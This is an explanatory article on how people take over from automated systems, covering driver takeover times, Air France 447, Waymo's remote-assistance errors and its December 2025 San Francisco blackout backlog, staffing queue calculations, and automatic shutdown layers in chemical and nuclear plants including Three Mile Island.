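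Koopman argues that the often-quoted 10 seconds may be enough to take the wheel on a straight, empty road. If the car requests a takeover because the scene ahead is chaotic, the driver may need 45 seconds or even a minute. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1,625 metres in 45 seconds. Hardly any car sensor can recognise a hazard at that distance, so a warning that early would have to come from another source, such as a map or a report of roadworks. Otherwise the car must first slow down or stop. Koopman suggests that a person whom the system calls only occasionally may be able to help only after the car has stabilised itself.

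The 45 seconds is Koopman's estimate, not an experimental result. It does not conflict with the average of 2.72 seconds, because the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers acted, while Koopman is estimating how soon they could act sensibly in a difficult situation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night on autopilot while the captain rested outside the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two co-pilots announced within about a second that he had the controls, so the handover was excellent if judged only by takeover time.

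The aircraft was flying normally, and the crew needed only to hold its attitude and thrust steady until the readings returned, which took less than a minute. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the co-pilot held the nose up for most of the descent. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he could not make sense of the situation in time either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

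French accident investigators criticised the information that the crew received. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no cockpit display showed this clearly. The stall warning was also misleading because the software treated very low airspeed readings as invalid and silenced it. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings recovered and the warning started again, as if lowering the nose had caused the problem.

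The crew had nearly six times Koopman's 45 seconds, so extra time alone would not have saved them. The system might have helped by explaining at handover which measurement had failed and what the aircraft was doing.

### Loss of practice

The investigators also found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Airline crews rarely fly manually at that height because the autopilot is usually flying the plane.

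The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why operators may struggle to take over in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper that drew mainly on industrial plants. Designers automate a task partly because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people to deal with whatever they could not automate. The operator must then monitor the system and take over when it fails. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for months may be clumsy at the controls. The task is also harder than normal, because a takeover usually happens when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also cites research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for much more than half an hour.

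One of Bainbridge's ironies is that the most reliable systems, whose operators rarely need to step in, may require the most spending on training. Airlines can send pilots to a simulator every few months, but a carmaker can hardly do the same with its customers. An owner whose car requests a takeover twice a year will be close to a beginner each time.

Practice makes takeovers faster. In the within-study comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, participants took back control one second faster on average the second time than the first. It is unclear whether the benefit lasts for months, since participants in such experiments often face the second takeover soon after the first.

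Remote operators of robotaxis are better placed to take over than car owners, because they answer requests throughout their shift. However, they still get little practice with unusual ones.

### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next.

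The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the stopped bus. There was no crash.

Many of the problems in earlier cases did not occur here. The car detected a possible problem, stopped in a suitable place, sent a relevant question and received a prompt answer. However, the outcome would have been better with no answer, provided that the car was designed to stay where it was if nobody replied.

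The NTSB has not yet established why the agent answered "No". *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation looks likely. According to the report, the Waymo agents who need no US licence work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The car had stopped for a bus whose stop arms stayed out, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

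The incident was one of many in Austin, where Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen school-bus violations by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week without a collision and do better than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year in the district. That comparison is hard to assess without knowing how many buses each group met. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that US regulators opened an inquiry on 9 November into whether Waymo's software fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. The NTSB's preliminary account describes an agent's answer in only one incident, so wrong advice may explain few of the others.

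### Can a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this when the advice conflicts with something it has detected clearly, such as a pedestrian on a road that an agent says is free. But the car in Austin presumably asked about the bus because it could not settle the question itself, so it had less information with which to reject the answer.

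It could still have weighed the answer against its own estimate. Suppose the software had put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that agents get such questions wrong 3% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.03) / (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.97) ≈ 0.22

With a 22% chance that children are crossing to a bus, the car should stay where it is and ask a second agent. If the software had started at 50%, the same "No" from the agent would have lowered the chance to 3%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the cause of the software's uncertainty. If low sun had washed out the camera image, the software and the agent would both have relied on the same bad picture. A second agent would then add little, and waiting would be safer.

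Koopman describes a similar mistake in San Francisco, where a remote assistant told a Waymo that a red traffic light was green. The car entered the junction as another vehicle was crossing with the right of way. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), a copy of a report that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, probably describes the same event but does not mention a remote agent. According to the report, the car moved off on red, detected a moped and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. The two did not touch, and Waymo reported no injuries.

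If the two accounts describe the same event, the car's own safeguards only partly worked. It braked for the moped, which it could detect, but it did not catch the mistake about the light. The rider still fell, which supports Koopman's view that whoever gives such advice is effectively driving.

### Automation bias and the wording of questions

People who work with automation tend to rely on its output and neglect other information, a mistake called automation bias. In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Participants with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

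A remote agent can have the same bias, because the screen may show the car's interpretation along with the camera pictures. If the software has labelled a school bus as an ordinary bus or drawn a path around it, the agent may agree. However, the bias does not explain the Austin answer well, since the car had stopped and its question was neutral.

Rarity may be a better explanation, because people searching for a target overlook it more often when it seldom appears. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If nearly all questions about bus signals concern ordinary buses or school buses with their lights off, an agent gets used to answering "No". A more sensitive trigger makes this worse, because it sends the agent more cases in which nothing is wrong. Other drivers may also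 have influenced the agent, since four vehicles had passed the bus before the reply.

The wording of a question can change the answer too. In 1974, Loftus and Palmer showed people a film of a car accident, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later they asked whether there had been any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of the "smashed" group remembered some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group. The experiment tested memory, whereas an agent is looking at a live picture, but when that picture is poor, the agent can also fill in missing details with what they expect to see.

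The question in Austin asked two things at once, though it did not obviously push the agent towards "No". An agent who mistook the school bus for an ordinary bus would answer "No", as would one who recognised it but overlooked its lights, and the car could not distinguish the two errors. The question also asked for a fact rather than permission, so the agent may not have been thinking about the consequence.

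A better prompt would have separate questions for whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its lights are flashing or its stop arms are out. It would also include "cannot tell" as an answer and a notice that the car is set to drive past. The company could also require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets the car move, but accept one agent's answer if it keeps the car stopped. The extra delay would inconvenience the traffic behind, but a wrong "No" could kill a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only hold the car for a minute.

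### Remote assistance and remote driving

The mistakes in Austin and San Francisco happened during remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If the delay is the same both ways, sending a picture to an agent and getting a response back takes about 0.3 seconds for the US centres and 0.5 seconds for those abroad, plus the agent's thinking time.

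Delay would matter a great deal to a remote driver, who would be steering by an outdated picture while the car received each correction late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds and 6.9 metres in half a second. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent figure for remote assistance. Among the companies that answered, average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the worst case at one company was 500 milliseconds. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures.

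When a car has stopped to wait for advice, a half-second delay matters less than the several seconds the agent takes to look and answer, because the scene may change in that time. A bus that was loading may have pulled away, or a child may have stepped out. The car should therefore check the scene again before acting on the advice, at least for anything it can detect itself.

Waiting also removes most of the need for a fast takeover. According to the expert interviews in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the vehicle notifies the operator during its minimal risk manoeuvre. The operator connects, assesses the situation and normally takes over only once the vehicle is in a safe state, usually standing still. This sequence suits both kinds of remote operation.

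Remote driving is more useful than remote assistance when a vehicle needs help over a long stretch. Hans and Walter consider a driverless lorry on a road with missing lane markings. A remote driver can steer it for several miles, whereas remote assistance can solve only one local problem at a time, and the lorry has to stop for each. Remote driving also works better at roadworks and accident scenes. Remote assistance works better on a patchy mobile network, and both have limited value in fog or heavy rain. Hans works for a company that sells remote driving, and he and Walter reasoned about one kind of lorry route without running an experiment. Their main points still seem sound, and they do not favour remote driving throughout.

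Companies reduce the risk of remote control by limiting the operator's actions. Tesla told Markey's office that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo says it has never used remote driving on US roads. Some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but this has happened only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In half a second, a car travels 2.2 metres at 10 mph and less than half a metre at 2 mph. Hans and Walter also describe shared control, in which the vehicle's automatic emergency brake can override a remote driver who is about to hit something.

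Neither kind of operator can do much about a pedestrian who runs into the road, so Hans and Walter conclude that the vehicle must be able to handle most moving hazards by itself.

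## What happens when many systems ask for help at once?

A remote agent can usually answer within seconds when one vehicle stops and asks for help, but when hundreds stop for the same reason, replies can take so long that the waiting vehicles become a hazard. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses that Saturday, according to Fortune, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. A car can do this unaided, but sometimes it asks a remote agent to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's robotaxi regulators, that a car that has asked waits until an agent replies. A car that got no reply would therefore stay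 where it was, even in a traffic lane.

The first traffic lights failed at about noon, but Waymo saw no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests from its cars rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Night was falling, but Waymo has not said whether darkness made its cars ask more often. The company had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributes part of the congestion to the backlog of requests.

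Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the others manually. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

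The city's account is harsher. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the emergency services, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed fire crews at the burning substation and on the way to a second fire. In seven incidents, Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes many more cases went unrecorded because its staff had more urgent work, but concedes that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's.

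Dispatchers also struggled to reach the company. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the message that all the reported locations were clear came at 8:24 p.m. Dispatchers had faced the same problem during an emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls without an effective response and the mayor again had to send a text.

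Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the totals three weeks later, but not how long each stop lasted, so outsiders cannot tell how long a typical car waited for an answer.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 vehicles

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The agents take requests from any car in the fleet as they arrive, rather than watching particular cars. Human Progress (2026) cites the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, which seems right for an ordinary day.

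Ratios of operators to vehicles are hard to compare between companies because operators do different jobs. A remote driver is occupied for as long as the vehicle needs driving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) estimates that 125 remote drivers could serve 250 lorries, or one for every two, with an average wait below 20 minutes. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule.

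How often vehicles ask for help and how long each answer takes matter more. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their operators step in, and all seven refused to disclose it, so the following example uses assumed figures.

Suppose that each of 3,000 vehicles asks once an hour and that a reply takes one minute. The vehicles then create 3,000 minutes of work per hour, which keeps 50 agents busy on average. Exactly 50 agents would not be enough, because requests arrive irregularly and the queue would keep growing. Call centres estimate how many more they need with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. If *A* is the average number of busy agents and *N* the number on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is

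*P* = *K* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *Aᴺ⁻¹*/(*N* − 1)! + *K*)

where *K* = (*Aᴺ*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

With 55 agents, about 38% of requests would wait, for 12 seconds on average. On these assumptions, 70 agents would be more than enough, because only about one request in 200 would wait, for an average of three seconds.

Now suppose that the traffic lights fail in one city, where 800 of the vehicles are driving, and that each of these asks for help after every three minutes of driving. The 70 agents can answer 70 requests a minute. Each vehicle goes through a cycle of three minutes' driving, a wait of *w* minutes and one minute with an agent, so the 800 vehicles together send 800/(3 + *w* + 1) requests a minute. The queue stops growing when this equals 70, which gives

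*w* = 800/70 − 3 − 1 ≈ 7.4 minutes

At any moment, about 210 vehicles are driving, 70 are receiving an answer and 520 are waiting in the queue. The other 2,200 vehicles, in cities where the lights still work, also need help occasionally. If each of them asks once per hour of driving and joins the same queue, everyone's wait rises to about 15 minutes, so one city's blackout would delay vehicles in the others.

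The result depends heavily on how long agents take to reply. If they needed only 20 seconds, the 800 vehicles would wait about half a minute. Waymo says its replies normally take seconds, so assuming a full minute may be too pessimistic. But Waymo also told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that agents may answer only the types of request they are certified to handle, so fewer than 70 may be available for any one question.

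Delays can also cause further delays. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might tell a car to proceed while the car in front was still waiting for its own answer. This would waste the agent's time, and the car might have to ask again.

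### One cause, many requests

The Erlang C formula and the model of a team supervising a fleet in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) both assume that requests arrive independently. This is reasonable when one car meets a fallen branch and another, miles away, meets a double-parked lorry. Busy and quiet moments then largely cancel out. If an average of 50 requests are in progress, the standard deviation is only about seven, so 20 spare agents cover nearly all the variation.

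A blackout removes this protection. If the same requests arrived in batches of 100, the average would still be 50, but the standard deviation would also be about 50, and each batch would outnumber the 70 agents as soon as it arrived. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied such queues and found that batches strongly affect performance. They focused mainly on batches in which one vehicle sends several possible future scenes to different people, but they note that their results also apply to bursts of requests. They still found remote support far more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

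Goodall's estimates show how far demand could exceed staffing if many vehicles needed help at once. If automated vehicles did all the driving in the United States, and each needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support them. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any given moment. If all of them needed an operator at once, the city would require nearly eight times that national workforce.

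Drone fleets have the same problem. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) tested fleets that used a related formula, Erlang B, to set the number of spare drones. A planner who looked only at average demand would have missed almost all the cases in which the spares ran out, because 95% of them in one scenario and all of them in another fell within the busiest tenth of five-minute periods.

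Many vehicles can also stop at once for reasons other than a power cut. A malfunction caused the mass stoppage in Wuhan. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how Waymos idling in gridlock over the 4 July holiday in 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Agents could have answered every request immediately and still not moved those cars, because the cars needed electricity or a tow truck. The number of recovery crews can therefore matter as much as the number of agents.

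### Extra staff and priorities

The obvious remedy is to call in more people. After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for federal rules to guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo says it can shift work between its four centres and bring in more agents when needed.

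In the example with 800 vehicles, doubling the staff from 70 to 140 would cut the wait from 7.4 minutes to 1.7. Removing the queue would take about 200 agents. The old Chinese ratio would have required 267, but keeping that many people idle on ordinary days would cancel much of the saving from having no drivers. On-call staff are cheaper, but they need time to log in. In San Francisco, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. On-call staff are therefore most useful when the company can anticipate the problem.

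Ranking requests by urgency costs less. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system, which should let an agent help a car in front of an ambulance before one on a quiet side street. If a tenth of the requests are urgent, agents can answer those almost at once while the others wait a little longer. Choosing the right order can also reduce the total delay, because releasing the first car in a blocked lane may free the five behind it.

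But somebody has to know which requests are urgent. A car may not detect that it is in the way of a fire engine two streets back. On Grant Avenue, the city sent Waymo two electronic messages to avoid the area, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo car still blocked an arriving fire crew, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold. A priority system needs a separate line for emergency services, with its own staff, so that a surge in vehicle requests cannot block the calls that would help staff identify the urgent ones.

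### One answer for many vehicles

When hundreds of cars request help at dark traffic signals, their requests partly overlap. An agent needs to check only once whether a power cut is the cause, because the answer applies to the whole district. Each car also needs to know whether its own junction is clear, which can change from second to second and is usually best determined with the car's own sensors.

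Waymo's fix uses this. The company can now tell cars in a region that it has a blackout, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. Waymo says they can navigate the junctions "more decisively". An alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. The change moves many decisions from operators back to the system, within limits people have set, namely the marked region and the rules for a four-way stop.

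This seems the most effective of the remedies for a plain blackout. In the example, the queue disappears if the vehicles can settle about seven in ten of their questions alone. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and more than 7,000 crossings suggest that its cars could already manage most dark signals. Chow's rule also supports this, because the wait counts against asking. A request that is worthwhile when the answer takes ten seconds may not be when it takes ten minutes. But a long queue does not make the crossing safer. If the car cannot tell whether a junction is clear, the better response to a long wait is to pull out of the way.

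A shared answer also spreads mistakes. Suppose agents get such questions wrong 3% of the time. If they answer 800 cars separately, about 24 cars receive a wrong answer. If one agent answers for all 800, there is a 3% chance that every car receives the wrong answer. The average number of errors is the same, but hundreds of cars making the same mistake at once is much worse than 24 scattered errors. A company can check a shared answer more carefully because there is only one to check. Having a second agent work independently would reduce the chance of a shared mistake to about 0.1% and take a minute or so. The answer should also expire after a set time, because the power may return to one street before the next.

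During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand on several main roads. A car that acts more decisively at a dark signal is more dangerous when an officer is directing traffic there. Waymo's recall of November 2026 concerned cars that stopped following an officer's directions when the officer was out of view. A car should therefore lose its permission to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop once it has detected an officer nearby, even if other traffic then hides the officer.

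### Withdrawing the fleet early

A company can also reduce demand by taking vehicles off the road. With 70 agents and the assumed request rate, the queue disappears once fewer than 280 vehicles are driving in the affected city. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its vehicles began to have problems. The timing of incident reports to the city supports this, as they peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. A company can stop accepting passengers immediately, but a car waiting in a junction still has to move, and a car driving back to a Waymo facility has to cross more dark signals. Waymo's facilities also had power cuts, so parking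 nearby was probably better than driving back for many of the cars, if they could find a space.

In mid-November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco only after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, with more storms forecast for Thanksgiving, it announced a pause across the Bay Area in advance (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

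Withdrawing robotaxis early leaves passengers without transport, sometimes because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. This will do more harm if many people rely on robotaxis, especially during an evacuation. Earthquakes also come without a forecast, so companies can't withdraw vehicles beforehand. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. Such a plan could set the threshold for withdrawal in advance, for example a certain number of unanswered requests, so that nobody has to argue about it while the queue is growing.

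### When the connection fails too

Several experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars off from their operators, since it also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later blamed the backlog and did not mention a lost connection. In a larger disaster, both could happen at once. Extra agents would then be useless, and a car could use a shared answer only if it had received it before the network failed.

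A car that gets no answer has to rely on what it can do by itself. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told Senator Markey that if nobody answers a lorry's request, for whatever reason, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars can drive on to a suitable place and pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. But its filing on the blackout says that cars with an open request waited for the answer. If both documents describe the same software, a car that lost its connection would have cleared the junction, but a car still connected to an overloaded agent stayed in it. In both cases, the car needs a deadline after which it stops waiting and moves out of the way if it can do so safely.

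Remote driving depends even more on the connection. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes limiting where a vehicle may be driven remotely according to whether it could stop safely after losing contact. The same test would suit cars that rely on remote advice, since they also need somewhere acceptable to wait if no reply comes. If hundreds of cars pulled over at once, they would compete for the same kerb space, so the company would have to check that the whole fleet could stop safely, as well as each car.

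## Why do industrial plants and medical devices often act first and call the operator afterwards?

A robotaxi can usually stand still until remote help answers, but an overheating chemical reactor becomes more dangerous by the minute. Plant designers therefore automate the most important protective actions. The equipment shuts the process down without waiting for an operator, who looks for the cause afterwards.

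### Control, alarm and shutdown

Consider a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat and cooling water carries it away. It might have three layers of protection:

1. The normal control system holds the temperature near 160 °C by opening and closing the cooling valve.
2. At 180 °C an alarm sounds, and an operator has to find the cause and correct it, for example by starting a standby pump.
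3. At 200 °C a separate set of sensors, logic and valves cuts off the supply of raw materials, without asking anyone.

If the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, the operator has 10 minutes between the alarm and the shutdown. The alarm escalates the problem to the operator, and the shutdown is the default if the operator does not respond. Because the shutdown depends on the temperature rather than a deadline, it also protects the plant when an operator responds promptly but does the wrong thing.

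The operator is still worth asking when there is time. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) points out that a person can diagnose a false alarm and so prevent an unnecessary shutdown.

Real plants have more layers. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* reproduces a diagram from the standard IEC 61511 in which the layers run from the design of the process to the emergency response of the surrounding community. The standard covers automatic safety systems in the process industries, such as refineries and chemical works. It applies the principles of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software.

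### Layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers decide how many layers a hazard needs with layer-of-protection analysis, a simplified calculation that Kosmowski (2009) describes for both automatic systems and human operators. It starts with how often the hazard arises, *f*, and multiplies this by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

accidents per year = *f* × *p₁* × *p₂* × …

The engineers then compare the result with the accident rate that the company or regulator will tolerate. If it is too high, they add a layer or make one more reliable. The standards grade automatic safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL):

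| Layer | How often it fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Operator's response to an alarm (usual assumption) | 1 time in 10 |
| Automatic shutdown, SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| Automatic shutdown, SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic shutdown, SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Automatic shutdown, SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a plant's cooling fails once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. If the only protection is an operator who misses one alarm in 10, the plant has 0.01 accidents a year, or one every 100 years. If the only protection is a shutdown system that fails one time in 100, it has 0.001 accidents a year, or one every 1,000 years. If the plant has both and they fail independently, it has 0.0001 accidents a year, or one every 10,000 years.

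The assumption that an operator fails 1 time in 10 is a convention, and a plant must meet certain conditions to use it. According to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, the person responding must not be the one who caused the problem, and must be able to finish in time. The alarm must be clear, the operator must be trained and have written steps to follow, and the plant should have evidence that all this works. Claiming a lower failure rate requires a detailed study of human reliability. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* adds that nuisance alarms and alarm floods also affect the operator's performance. An operator facing 200 alarms at once may well miss more than 1 in 10.

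### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown share a temperature sensor, and the sensor is faulty in one emergency out of 200. The alarm still fails one time in 10 overall and the shutdown one time in 100, but both fail in about 0.55% of emergencies instead of 0.1%. The expected accident rate is then 0.00055 a year, more than five times the figure in the safety calculation.

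A shared part is a bigger problem if it also causes the hazard. If a temperature sensor reads too low, for example, the control system reduces the cooling and the alarm stays silent. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* therefore allows the 1-in-10 figure only if the alarm shares no sensors, networks or input cards with whatever caused the hazard.

In December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank. The alarms relied on the same gauge, so they gave no separate protection against its failure and never sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it lacked the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position, and nobody had noticed that it wasn't working. The tank overflowed, and the explosion that followed injured 43 people.

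### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators go further and assume that operators do nothing useful at first. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to expect automatic systems that keep a plant safe for about 30 minutes without human action. European regulators have a similar rule for reactors, but they count from the start of the fault, while the British regulator counts from when operators are alerted. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

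The 30-minute rule rests on the premise that people make the most mistakes just after something has gone wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR concedes that the figure does not come from an analysis of how long operators need. The rule is mainly a way to size equipment. For example, an emergency tank should hold enough cooling water for the first half-hour.

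The rule can force a designer to automate a task that a person could probably do. Suppose a cooling system must start within 45 minutes of the first alarm, and someone needs 12 minutes to walk to a valve and 8 minutes to open it. A quick crew might finish in 25 minutes. But the safety analysis must allow 30 minutes for diagnosis before the walk begins, for a total of 50 minutes, so the designer has to automate the valve or find more time. ONR accepts exceptions for simple cases, such as a crane driver who is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

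The United States has no equally simple rule. Plants there can calculate times for each task using an American Nuclear Society standard, currently *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) that more and more plants were relying on operators instead of automatic systems, sometimes without good reason.

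At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, for example, operators needed more than 10 manual actions to switch the emergency cooling to recirculated water. A new procedure assumed that the crew had 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The NRC found that the plant had ignored plausible operator errors. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the failure of a key valve, so the crews had never practised the hardest version of the task.

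The NRC's 1982 analysis in *Item B-17* assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The NRC called the uncertainties very large. The figures fit the idea behind the 30-minute rule, since the assumed operator failure rate falls tenfold with time. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without requiring more automation because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

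### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania switched off emergency cooling that had started correctly. The chronology in NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) gives these approximate times:

- **0 seconds:** The pumps that supplied the steam generators with water failed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose and a relief valve opened.
- **9 to 12 seconds:** The reactor shut down automatically.
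- **12 to 15 seconds:** The relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.
- **2 minutes:** Emergency pumps started automatically and injected water.
- **4½ minutes:** The operators stopped one of these pumps. They stopped a second at 10½ minutes, and afterwards ran the emergency cooling only on and off.
- **1 hour 15 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes:** They switched off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating. The core began to overheat soon afterwards.
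- **2 hours 20 minutes:** They closed off the leaking valve.

The reactor had shut itself down within seconds, but shutdown alone is not a safe state. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at about 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 1% a couple of hours later. Without cooling, this heat is enough to melt the core.

The operators stopped the pumps because a gauge led them to believe there was too much water. The gauge measured the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit and pushing water into this tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators' training had also taught them not to overfill the tank. A light on the control panel was misleading too, because it went out when the relief valve received the command to close, whether or not the valve actually closed.

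Part of the core melted, though according to NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* the small release of radioactivity had no detectable health effects. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on. But it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause and examined what had confused the operators. That seems fair, since a misleading gauge and unsuitable training would probably have confused other crews too.

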